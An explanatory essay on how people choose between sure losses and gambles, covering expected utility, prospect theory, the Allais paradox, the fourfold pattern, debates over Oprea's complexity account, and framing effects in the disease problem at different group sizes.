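# Do people prefer certain doom to an uncertain gamble? Certainty effects and ambiguity aversion in choices about catastrophe

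## What exactly is being chosen between?

Psychologists and economists have studied choices between sure things and gambles for decades, and philosophers have argued over which of those choices are rational. The common belief that people dislike uncertainty so much that they would rather accept a certain bad outcome than gamble on a better one is too loose to test, because it doesn't specify the outcome or the gamble. The bad outcome might be an unwelcome loss or the worst thing that could happen, and the gamble might be a good bet or a terrible one.

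When the abdominal aorta, the main artery of the belly, ruptures, surgeons can try to repair it, but many patients die during the operation or soon after. The case report *Aortic dissection presenting with Hemoptysis* gives figures from an earlier study of 157 such patients, of whom 110 had surgery and 47 received palliative care. Within 30 days, 31.7 percent of the patients who had open surgery died, as did 40.8 percent of those whose aorta was repaired from inside the vessel. All the palliative patients died within three days. The two groups were probably not alike, since doctors tend to steer the frailest patients away from surgery, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the 47 an operation would have saved. But a patient fit enough for surgery faces near-certain death within the week without it and roughly a one-in-three chance of death within the month with it, so choosing the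 operation doesn't require a liking for gambles.

Outside medicine, people often disagree about whether a choice is between certain doom and a gamble. For example, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

### The vocabulary of risky choice

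An outcome is anything that can result from a choice and that matters to the person choosing, such as ten more years of life for the patient, or none. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is. If the patient has a 0.7 chance of surviving the operation, the chance of dying is 0.3. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If survivors live ten more years, the operation has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 years. This is the average over many patients in the same position, each of whom lives either ten more years or none.

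Decision theorists use a number called utility to measure how much a person cares about an outcome, since years and dollars don't measure that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* repeats an example that Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738. A lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. It can be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but not for a pauper. Suppose 9,000 ducats carry 8 units of utility for the pauper and 20,000 only 10, because the first few thousand already buy food and shelter. The ticket is then worth 5 units to him, less than the 8 units that 9,000 ducats are worth.

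Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, tells people to pick the option with the highest average utility:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

where each x is a possible outcome, p is its probability and u(x) is its utility. The sizes of the utilities matter here as well as their order. In another of the encyclopedia's examples a walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain. Let getting wet be worth 0, carrying an umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then yields 5 and leaving it yields 4. Change the utilities to 2, 4 and 8, which keeps them in the same order, and leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. Two people can therefore agree about the odds, agree about which outcomes are better than which, and still choose differently without either of them making a mistake.

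Economists reserve the word risk for uncertainty in which the probabilities are known. If they are unknown or only partly known, the uncertainty is called ambiguity. Tanaka, Fujino and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference with two bowls of chips in *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?* The first bowl holds 12 blue and 12 red chips, so a player who draws blind has a 0.5 chance of blue. The second also holds 24 chips, but the player doesn't know the mix.

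A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. For instance, they would choose five more years of life for certain over a coin flip between ten more years and none. A risk-seeking person would choose the coin flip. The reference point is the situation from which a person counts gains and losses. Five more years is a gain of five years for a patient who expected to die this week, but a loss of five years for one who expected to live another ten.

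### Three forms of the choice

We can use these terms to describe three different choices, each of which might be taken for a choice between a certain harm and an uncertain one.

| Form | Sure option | Gamble | Expected loss (sure option / gamble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-average choice | 400 people die | 2/3 chance that 600 die, 1/3 chance that nobody dies | 400 deaths / 400 deaths |
| Nothing-to-lose choice | 600 people die | 2/3 chance that 600 die, 1/3 chance that nobody dies | 600 deaths / 400 deaths |
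| Small-chance choice | A household pays $300 | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the $200,000 that is all it owns | $300 / $200 |

The figures for the equal-average choice come from a problem about a disease outbreak that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. Because the two averages are equal, they give no reason to prefer either option, and the choice reveals a person's attitude to risk. The sure option, in which 400 of the 600 people in danger die, also guarantees that 200 live. Someone who chooses it gives up the chance of saving everyone in order to secure those 200 survivors, which is very different from preferring certain doom.

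The nothing-to-lose choice differs by a single number. The sure option now kills as many people as the gamble does at its worst, so it no longer protects against the worst outcome. The gamble therefore dominates, meaning that it is never worse and may be better. In the umbrella problem, sensible people could choose differently because the sizes of their utilities differed. Here only the order of the outcomes matters, so anyone who prefers no deaths to 600 has reason to gamble. The choice facing the patient with the ruptured aorta is close to this form but doesn't quite fit it, because an operation can cause pain, or death a day or two sooner than the untreated rupture would have.

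In the small-chance choice, by contrast, the certain option is tolerable and the gamble could end in ruin. A household that pays the $300 gives up $100 on average, but paying may still be sensible. It maximizes expected utility if losing everything would hurt more than 1,000 times as much as losing $300. Everything the household owns is only about 667 times $300, but the last dollars pay for food and rent, so the condition isn't far-fetched. People who buy this sort of protection choose certainty in order to avoid doom.

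Taken literally, "certain doom" describes the sure option only in the nothing-to-lose choice. Most experiments use the equal-average choice or the small-chance choice, perhaps because the answer to the nothing-to-lose choice seems too obvious to test. These choices are easy to confuse. A finding that people pay to remove a remote chance of ruin is evidence that they fear ruin, not that they would accept it if it were certain.

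These forms of choice blend into one another. If the sure loss in the equal-average choice rises from 400 deaths to 500, the gamble is better by 100 expected deaths, and a moderately risk-averse person may switch to it. At 550, a very risk-averse person might still choose the sure loss because it guarantees 50 survivors. At 600, it guarantees none, so that reason no longer applies. Small-chance and equal-average choices can also overlap. If the household's payment were $200 instead of $300, its problem would be both. The size of the probability would then matter, because people may well treat a chance of 1 in 1,000 differently from a chance of 2 in 3, even when the averages tie in both cases.

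### Four ideas behind "people hate uncertainty"

The saying that people hate uncertainty runs together at least four ideas, and they make different predictions about the choices in the table.

The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to an outcome that is certain over one that is merely probable. Suppose a person prefers a sure $30 to an 80 percent chance of $45, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $45 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. This makes the $30 uncertain, but it can't change which option has the higher expected utility, so no set of utilities accounts for both choices.

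That example concerns a gain, but by definition the certainty effect gives extra weight to any sure outcome, including a loss. In the equal-average choice, if a person counts each death as a loss, the effect makes 400 sure deaths look worse and the gamble look better by comparison. It makes certain doom look worse for the same reason, so using it to argue that the public is resigned to disaster gets the direction of the effect wrong.

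Risk aversion favours the sure option in both the equal-average choice and the small-chance choice. But people who are risk-averse about gains aren't necessarily risk-averse about losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, report that people commonly prefer the gamble when one option is a sure loss and the other carries a "substantial probability" of losing more. A "substantial probability" covers a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths, but not the household's 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin.

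Risk aversion, however strong, doesn't justify choosing certain doom either. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, so it adds nothing. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but puts great weight on having a guaranteed minimum. The entry uses the pair to argue that the label "risk aversion" covers two different motives. If the choice were instead between no coffee for certain and the same coin flip, both drinkers should flip the coin, because the first still wants one cup and the second is guaranteed nothing either way.

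Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a gamble with known odds over a comparable gamble with unknown odds, such as the bowl with 12 blue chips over the bowl with the undisclosed mix. It doesn't by itself predict how someone will choose between a gamble and a sure thing. That also requires a rule for valuing gambles whose odds are unclear. One cautious rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to compute the expected utility under every probability the person considers possible and use the lowest. If the chance of 600 deaths in the equal-average choice is somewhere between 1/2 and 5/6 instead of exactly 2/3, and every life counts the same, the expected toll is between 300 and 500 deaths. The rule values the gamble at 500 deaths, so it favours the sure loss of 400. Ambiguity can therefore lead a person to accept a sure loss that they would have gambled to avoid if the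 odds were known.

Ambiguity aversion of this kind could leave a person indifferent between certain doom and the gamble, but it wouldn't make doom the better option. If the chance of rescue in the nothing-to-lose choice could be anything from zero to 1/3, the worst case is that the gamble has no chance of success and all 600 people die. The same number die under the sure option, so the two are tied under the cautious rule.

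The last idea is the distress of not knowing, which is a feeling rather than a preference among bets. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires. One item that Tanaka and colleagues used, "I'd rather know bad news than stay in a state of uncertainty," is very close to the popular saying. But a person who agrees with it may only want a biopsy result today instead of next week. Hearing the result early doesn't change whether the tumour is malignant, and the person can still very much want good news. The researchers also found almost no relation between this distress and ambiguity aversion in a betting task (a correlation of −0.13), though with 26 participants they could easily have missed a modest one.

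Distress might still affect choices, since people may act to end the waiting. Cobos, Quintero and colleagues (2024), in *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards*, describe an earlier proposal that people who tolerate uncertainty poorly would take a 50 percent chance of 4 cents now rather than wait for a 70 percent chance of 6 cents. If so, distress would push them towards an option that is less certain and also worth less on average, at 2 cents against 4.2. In their own sample of 313 people, Cobos and colleagues found that the link between intolerance of uncertainty and these choices was virtually negligible. The stakes were a few cents and the waits a few seconds, so the result doesn't rule out an effect when the dread is serious.

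Of the four ideas, only this distress could give someone a reason to choose the worst outcome for certain, and only because it adds another harm to the gamble. Months of dread followed by disaster are worse than disaster alone. The gamble can therefore turn out worse than the sure option, so a person who chooses certain doom to avoid the dread did have something to lose by gambling.

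## Do people take a sure loss of money or gamble to avoid it?

Most people gamble to avoid a sure loss, at least when the loss is large, the odds of escaping it aren't tiny and the money is hypothetical. Psychologists found this in the 1970s while working on an older puzzle about gains.

### The Allais paradox

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked colleagues at a conference in Paris to make some awkward choices. In a common version in dollars, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

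Most people take the sure million in the first part and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second. Expected utility theory can't accommodate both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, a preference for the sure million means that

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). But preferring the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second part implies the opposite, 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m). No utilities satisfy both inequalities, however cautious or greedy the person is.

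The second part is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each option. Removing the same chance from both shouldn't change which option is better, but it means the million is no longer certain. Allais thought the usual pair of choices was reasonable, because someone who turns down a sure million and ends up with nothing feels a disappointment that someone who loses a long shot doesn't. His audience mostly treated the result as a curiosity.

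The Allais paradox might arise because people avoid zero, not because they seek certainty, since the sure million is also the only one of the four options that can't pay zero. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2021), in *Is the Allais paradox due to appeal of certainty or aversion to zero?*, added a choice that separates the two motives and found clear evidence only for the avoidance of zero. The distinction matters less for losses, because people have both reasons to avoid a sure loss: it is certain, and it rules out losing nothing.

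### The same problems with losses

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, simplified Allais's choices and then replaced every gain with a loss of the same size. They asked Israeli students to imagine stakes in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family's income was about 3,000 pounds a month. Ninety-five people answered each of these four problems.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
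|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4,000 | Win 3,000 for certain | 20% | 80% |
| 20% chance of winning 4,000 | 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 65% | 35% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | Lose 3,000 for certain | 92% | 8% |
| 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 42% | 58% |

The two problems about winning show the certainty effect, because most people switched from the smaller prize to the larger one when both probabilities were divided by four.

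With losses, 92 percent chose an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses 3,200 on average. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, to 20 and 25 percent, the majority chose the smaller loss. So people did care about the difference between losing 3,000 and losing 4,000 when neither loss was certain.

The certainty effect therefore makes people avoid a sure loss as well as favor a sure gain. Kahneman and Tversky also concluded that a dislike of uncertainty itself does not explain these choices. If people had taken the sure gain of 3,000 for that reason, they should also have accepted the sure loss of 3,000, which has no variability and a better average than the gamble, but only 8 percent did.

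### How prospect theory explains it

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky based on these problems, changes expected utility theory in two ways. It replaces utility with a value function, which applies to gains and losses from a reference point instead of to a person's total wealth. It also replaces the probabilities with a weighting function.

Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on both functions in their 1992 paper. A gain of x has a value of x^0.88. A loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. The 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the tendency of losses to count for more than gains of equal size. The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten as amounts grow, so that the step from losing 3,000 to losing 4,000 hurts less than the step from losing nothing to losing 1,000. For losses, the weight of a probability p is

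w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

An impossible outcome has a weight of 0 and a certain one has a weight of 1. In between, the function gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The formula for gains is the same, except that 0.61 replaces 0.69.

In the problem where 92 percent chose to gamble, the loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options, so it cancels out.

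1. The sure loss has a disvalue of 3,000^0.88, or about 1,148.
2. A loss of 4,000 has a disvalue of 4,000^0.88, or about 1,478.
3. To find the weight of an 80 percent chance, take 0.8^0.69 = 0.857 and 0.2^0.69 = 0.329, which add up to 1.187. Raising 1.187 to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.282, and 0.857 / 1.282 is about 0.669.
4. The gamble's disvalue is therefore 0.669 × 1,478, or about 989.

The ratio of 989 to 1,148 is about 0.86. The gamble is less bad than the sure loss, so the theory predicts gambling.

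The formula favors the gamble mainly because the sure loss keeps its full weight of 1 while the 80 percent chance is given a weight of only 0.669. If people used the true probability of 0.8, the gamble's disvalue would be 0.8 × 1,478, or about 1,182, and the sure loss would be marginally better. The flattening of the value function narrows the gap between the options but doesn't close it. The formula also reproduces the switch in the last row of the table. A 20 percent chance of losing 4,000 has a disvalue of about 380 and a 25 percent chance of losing 3,000 has one of about 337, which makes the smaller loss preferable.

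Kahneman and Tversky also asked about a loss that was very unlikely. People could lose 5 for certain or take a 0.1 percent chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is 5 either way. Here 83 percent accepted the sure loss. The calculation runs as before, with very different weights:

1. The sure loss of 5 has a disvalue of 5^0.88, or about 4.1.
2. The loss of 5,000 has a disvalue of 5,000^0.88, or about 1,799.
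3. The weight of a 0.1 percent chance is about 0.0084, more than eight times the true probability.
4. The gamble's disvalue is 0.0084 × 1,799, or about 15.1.

By this calculation, the gamble is about 3.7 times as bad as the sure loss, so the theory predicts that people will pay the 5. The flattening of the value function alone would make the gamble less than half as bad as the payment, but the inflated probability weight more than offsets this.

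### The fourfold pattern

Together, the two results show that people are risk-seeking about likely losses and risk-averse about unlikely ones. For gains, the pattern reverses. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a 0.1 percent chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5, 72 percent chose the gamble, as buyers of lottery tickets do. Tversky and Kahneman later called these four attitudes the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes.

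| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Small probability | Risk-seeking: gamble for the prize | Risk-averse: pay to remove the danger |
| Large probability | Risk-averse: take the sure gain | Risk-seeking: gamble to escape the loss |

The bottom right cell covers the choice between options with the same average loss when the loss is likely. The top right cell covers the choice when the chance of loss is small and the sure option is an insurance premium.

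The 1992 estimates also imply a probability at which people switch between paying and gambling. Suppose a person can either risk losing a sum with probability p or pay the gamble's average loss for certain. The two options are equally bad when w(p) = p^0.88, which holds at a probability of roughly one in four. The typical person would pay at lower probabilities and gamble at higher ones. This figure depends on estimates from 25 graduate students valuing hypothetical bets, and other people's switching points will differ.

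### Does the pattern hold up?

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They adjusted the amounts for local currencies and incomes, and had every participant answer all 17 items, whereas Kahneman and Tversky had split theirs among different groups. The results replicated for 94 percent of the items, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between items matched prospect theory's predictions, but the majorities were often smaller than in 1979. The stakes were again imaginary, so the study is strong evidence of what people in many countries think they would do, but weaker evidence of what they would do with their own money.

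Experiments with real money have given less clear results. In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund placed $22 in single dollar bills in front of each of 96 students at the University of New Mexico. The students considered six gambles, with a 10, 40 or 80 percent chance of winning or losing $20. Every student did both a choice task and a pricing task. In the choice task, they picked either the gamble or its expected value for certain. In the pricing task, they named the most they would pay to play a gamble or to avoid one. The experimenters then drew a random price, and the student paid it only if it was within their stated limit. Students therefore did best by naming their true limit.

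The prices fitted the fourfold pattern well. Students who did the pricing task first would pay $12.60 on average to avoid an 80 percent chance of losing $20, which is less than the expected loss of $16. But they would pay $5.70, almost three times the expected loss of $2, to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing the same amount.

The students' choices did not fit the theory and, if anything, ran opposite to it. Among the 64 students who did the choice task first, 41 percent gambled to avoid a sure loss of $16, while 69 percent gambled to avoid a sure loss of $2. Only 4 of the 64 made all four of the predicted choices at the low and high probabilities, the number expected if they had chosen by flipping coins. Harbaugh and colleagues then let the students look at all their prices and choices side by side and change any they liked. Many made changes, but the conflict between the two tasks remained.

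Pricing a gamble is an unfamiliar task, and a crude rule for doing it could produce the pattern by itself. Suppose a student starts halfway between the best and worst outcomes and moves somewhat towards the likelier one. The student might then price a 10 percent chance of losing $20 at $5 and an 80 percent chance at $13. The first price looks risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, but the student has no particular attitude to risk.

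These choices are hard to reconcile with those made in 1979, when 92 percent gambled, because people were choosing rather than pricing in both cases. One difference is that the students had received their money only minutes earlier. If it didn't yet feel like theirs, handing back $16 may not have felt like a loss. Harbaugh and colleagues doubt this because, judging by the prices, students seemed to treat the money as their own. Another difference is that the stakes were real but small. Harbaugh and colleagues describe a comparison by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which people were risk-seeking about hypothetical losses but risk-neutral about real ones. People may well imagine that they would gamble to escape a loss, but be less inclined to do so when the money is real. No experimenter can take a month's income from a participant, so we don't know whether people facing real losses of that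 size would choose as they do with small real losses or with large hypothetical ones.

### Preference or miscalculation?

Where the pattern does appear, Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that it comes largely from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth, rather than from how people feel about risk. If so, people should also show it in equally difficult tasks that involve no risk.

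Oprea described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. In one, 90 boxes each held a loss of $25 and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, the computer opened one box at random. Under the other rule, it opened all the boxes, added up the contents and divided by 100, so the participant was certain to lose $22.50. Oprea calls this riskless version a mirror. Participants valued both versions by going down a list of simple sure amounts and marking where they would switch from the boxes to the sure amount. This mirror is just a complicated description of a $22.50 loss, so no attitude to risk could justify valuing it at anything else.

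The 184 participants in the main experiment valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They treated a likely large loss as less bad than its average and an unlikely one as worse, even when nothing was left to chance. Oprea estimates that the fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who strayed further from the average in the direction of the pattern in one task also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern came from attitudes to risk alone, participants should have shown it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 percent did.

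The results barely changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. The pattern was stronger in people who decided fast, answered inconsistently or said they paid little attention. On this account, people see a complicated object, decide that valuing it carefully isn't worth the effort, and make a rough guess that varies too little with the probabilities.

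#### The dispute over confused participants

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They disagree with Oprea's interpretation and attribute the results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on questions testing whether they understood the lotteries and mirrors. Among the remaining quarter, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

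Uri Simonsohn, one of the four, set out the argument on the methods blog Data Colada. About 21 percent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of it, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Random answers also create the fourfold pattern in this kind of task, even if people have no attitude to risk and follow no rule of thumb. A 10 percent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, and most amounts on the list are higher, so a person who picks a row at random will usually overvalue it. A 90 percent chance is worth $22.50, and most amounts on the list are lower, so the same person will usually undervalue it.

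The argument applies to prices in general, including the ones that fitted the theory so well in New Mexico, but not to a straight choice between two options. Random answers push the result of such a choice towards 50 percent, so they can't explain why 92 percent gambled in one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems about losses and 83 percent declined to in another. The simple choices are therefore better evidence for the pattern than the later, more elaborate valuations. *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026) gives another reason for caution about prices. In its model, the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a price leads people to make errors in a consistent direction.

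In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of a mirror still differs from the correct amount in the direction of the fourfold pattern. Roughly three-quarters of all deviations go that way. He adds that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on, and by the last question the error rate had fallen by more than half. He also says his claim is narrower than the critics suppose. He argues that gambles are complex as well as risky, and that some errors people make with mirrors probably carry over to gambles. He doesn't claim that mirrors and gambles are the same or that attitudes to risk don't exist.

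Both sides describe the careful quarter accurately. The typical member of that group values the mirrors correctly, and those who don't mostly err in one direction. But careless answers would err in that direction too, because of where the correct amounts fall on the list. We therefore can't conclude from the lopsided errors that people used the same mental shortcut in both tasks rather than answering at random. Carelessness could also explain the correlation between the tasks, since someone who is careless in one is likely to be careless in the other. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a further test that also points to carelessness. Participants who reliably valued more money above less valued the mirrors much closer to the correct amounts.

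#### A larger test with simpler choices

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 people across several experiments to choose between options instead of valuing them. In the main experiment, 999 participants chose between a sure amount and a bag of coloured tickets, some worth $30 and the rest worth nothing. The sure amount was $1 more than the bag's expected value in half of the tasks and $1 less in the others, so a risk-neutral person would take it half of the time. Other tasks divided both options' chances of paying out by five, as Kahneman and Tversky had divided theirs by four. In the risk-free versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a calculation such as 0.8 × $30.

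To see who understood the task, the researchers asked most participants to fill in a table before each choice with the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid. In the risky tasks, these participants took the sure amount 74 percent of the time, and 15 percentage points less often when the probabilities were divided by five, which is the certainty effect again. In the risk-free tasks, they picked the better-paying option about 90 percent of the time. They chose the "sure" amount only slightly more than half the time, and dividing by five made a difference of 5 to 8 points.

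Much of the remaining resemblance came from people who mistook a risk-free task for a gamble. The certainty effect was also larger among participants who filled in the tables for the risky tasks correctly (15 points) than among those who made errors (8 points). If misreading the options caused the effect, we would expect it to be larger among those who made errors.

The experiments also bear on Oprea's defence of his training questions. Participants who got a practice question about the risk-free tasks wrong and had to correct it still mistook 27 percent of those tasks for gambles later on, compared with 5 percent for participants who had made no such error. Evidently, a good deal of confusion remained after participants corrected their answers.

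This is the best evidence so far that the certainty effect isn't merely confusion about the task, but it doesn't prove that the risky choices were sound. Bernheim and colleagues found that their tables missed many plain mistakes in the risk-free tasks, where they could check the answers, so the tables probably missed some in the risky tasks too. The main experiment also offered only gains, so although it supports the mechanism that makes a sure loss repellent, nobody in it had to choose between a sure loss and a gamble.

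### What the dispute implies for very large stakes

If the pattern comes from people putting too little effort into their choices, it should weaken when more is at stake, because careful thought becomes more worthwhile. Oprea found some evidence of this. When he multiplied the payments by five and recruited university students, the fourfold pattern shrank in both lotteries and mirrors, although the students' greater skill with numbers may account for part of the change. Even if people thought harder about an enormous sure loss, they might still gamble to avoid it, because a real catastrophe is far harder to evaluate than a set of boxes and few people get to practise on one.

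Oprea argues that governments shouldn't build these patterns into their decisions, since they reveal little about what people want. On his view, an official who learns that most citizens would gamble to avoid a sure national loss has no reason to gamble on their behalf, and should find out what they would choose once they understood the options. If his critics are right, people who understand a gamble still treat it as prospect theory describes. Their choices then express an attitude to risk that more explanation won't remove, and a government that respects its citizens' attitudes has some reason to take it into account. Both readings rest on bets of about $25 or $30, however, which are weak evidence for either recommendation.

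Whether the pattern is a preference or a mistake matters less for predicting behaviour. Prospect theory's formulas predict the same choice at every scale. If the losses of 3,000 and 4,000 are multiplied by a million, the gamble's disvalue is still 0.86 of the sure loss's, because the multiplier cancels. This scale invariance comes from the curve that Tversky and Kahneman chose to fit to modest sums. Nobody has observed it for losses in the billions or for losses of life.

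Kahneman and Tversky expected exceptions, noting that a person's aversion to losses may rise steeply near the amount that would force them to sell their house. The 1992 weights give an 80 percent chance a weight of 0.669, so the gamble is preferable only if the larger loss feels less than about 1.5 times as bad as the sure one. For losses of 3,000 and 4,000, the ratio is 1.29. If only the larger loss would cost the family its home, the ratio could easily exceed 1.5, and the theory would then predict that they accept the sure loss. If the sure loss would also cost them the house, the larger one may feel hardly any worse, and the case for gambling becomes stronger than in the original problem.

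## Does the pattern hold when the losses are human lives?

Whether people gamble with lives depends heavily on the wording of the choice, and also on who is choosing.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

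| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be saved | 72% | 28% |
| Dying | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman treat the two versions as the same choice because only the wording differs. If 600 people are in danger and 200 live, then 400 die, so both sure options end with 200 survivors and 400 dead. The gambles also match, since saving all 600 means nobody dies. Expected utility theory lets a person choose either option, depending on how much they value a guaranteed 200 survivors, but it doesn't let the choice change with the description. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* calls this requirement invariance.

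Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version, because the share choosing the sure option fell from 72 percent in the first version to 22 percent in the second. Psychologists call this shift the framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

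Prospect theory explains the shift by a change of reference point. In the saving version, people start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain. In the dying version, they start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. The formulas from 1992, which Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about money, predict both majorities:

1. In the saving version, the sure gain of 200 lives has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106. A 1/3 chance has a weight of about 0.336, so the gamble is worth 0.336 × 600^0.88, or about 94. The sure option wins.
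2. In the dying version, the sure loss of 400 lives has a disvalue of 400^0.88, or about 195, leaving out the loss-aversion multiplier because it cancels. A 2/3 chance has a weight of about 0.564, so the gamble has a disvalue of 0.564 × 600^0.88, or about 157. The gamble wins.

The certainty effect also appears with lives. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about an epidemic, most people preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, although the gamble would kill 80 people on average. But most also preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100.

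In a third version, the disease threatened lives only if a particular virus carried it, and the chance of that was 10 percent. If it did, one program meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80 percent chance of losing 100. Overall, the programs again carried a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives and an 8 percent chance of losing 100, yet people chose as they had when the 75 deaths were certain. The words "sure loss" put them off even though the loss was unlikely.

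### What happens as the group grows

Prospect theory's formulas are scale-invariant, so they predict the same choices whether 600 people are in danger or six billion. The psychologist X. T. Wang and several colleagues tested this by giving students the disease problem with groups of different sizes. Shimizu and Udagawa (2011), in *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size on people’s attitude*, collected Wang's results and then gave the problem to two samples of the Japanese public. The table shows the percentage who gambled in the saving version and then in the dying version. In Wang's column, the figures for six billion people come from a 2001 experiment and the others from a 1995 experiment.

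| People in danger | Wang and colleagues, students | Japan, interviews | Japan, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 / 70.0 | 43.4 / 54.0 | 43.6 / 63.8 |
| 60 | 67.5 / 65.0 | 32.6 / 58.4 | 34.3 / 47.5 |
| 600 | 40.0 / 68.0 | 31.2 / 45.5 | 29.6 / 46.8 |
| 6,000 | 40.9 / 61.4 | – | 24.8 / 43.1 |
| 60,000 | – | – | 26.1 / 43.0 |
| 6 billion | 36.0 / 66.0 | – | – |

The world's population was roughly six billion in 2001, so the gamble in that experiment carried a two-thirds chance of human extinction. The sure option killed four billion people and left two billion alive. Even so, 66 percent of the students who read the version worded in terms of deaths chose the gamble, compared with 36 percent of those who read the version worded in terms of lives saved. These figures are close to Wang's results for 600 people, as prospect theory predicts.

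But only 50 students read each version, so the true figure for the dying version could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to nearly four-fifths. The average losses in the two options are also equal only if we ignore future generations. Someone who cares about those generations has an extra reason to take the sure option, because its two billion survivors could have descendants.

The Japanese samples were much larger and contained hardly any students. In 2005, interviewers put the problem to 1,397 voters with an average age of 54 as part of a national opinion survey, and 966 of them chose an option. The 2010 online sample had 1,893 people with an average age of 42. In both samples and at every group size, more people gambled in the dying version than in the saving version, with a gap of 11 to 26 percentage points.

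But in the dying version, fewer than half of the Japanese participants gambled when 600 or more people were in danger. The figure was 45.5 percent for 600 people in the interviews and 43.0 percent for 60,000 people online. Across the three largest groups in the online survey, about 44 percent of 457 people gambled, which is too far below half to be easily explained by chance. This seriously qualifies the claim that people gamble to avoid sure deaths. The Japanese participants were more willing to gamble when they read about deaths, but with large groups most still accepted the sure loss.

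*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes two tests that researchers use for a framing effect. The easier test is whether more people gamble when they read about losses than when they read about gains. The harder test is whether most people avoid the gamble in one version and most take it in the other. Tversky and Kahneman's students showed the effect on both tests. When the group was large, the Japanese participants showed it only on the easier one.

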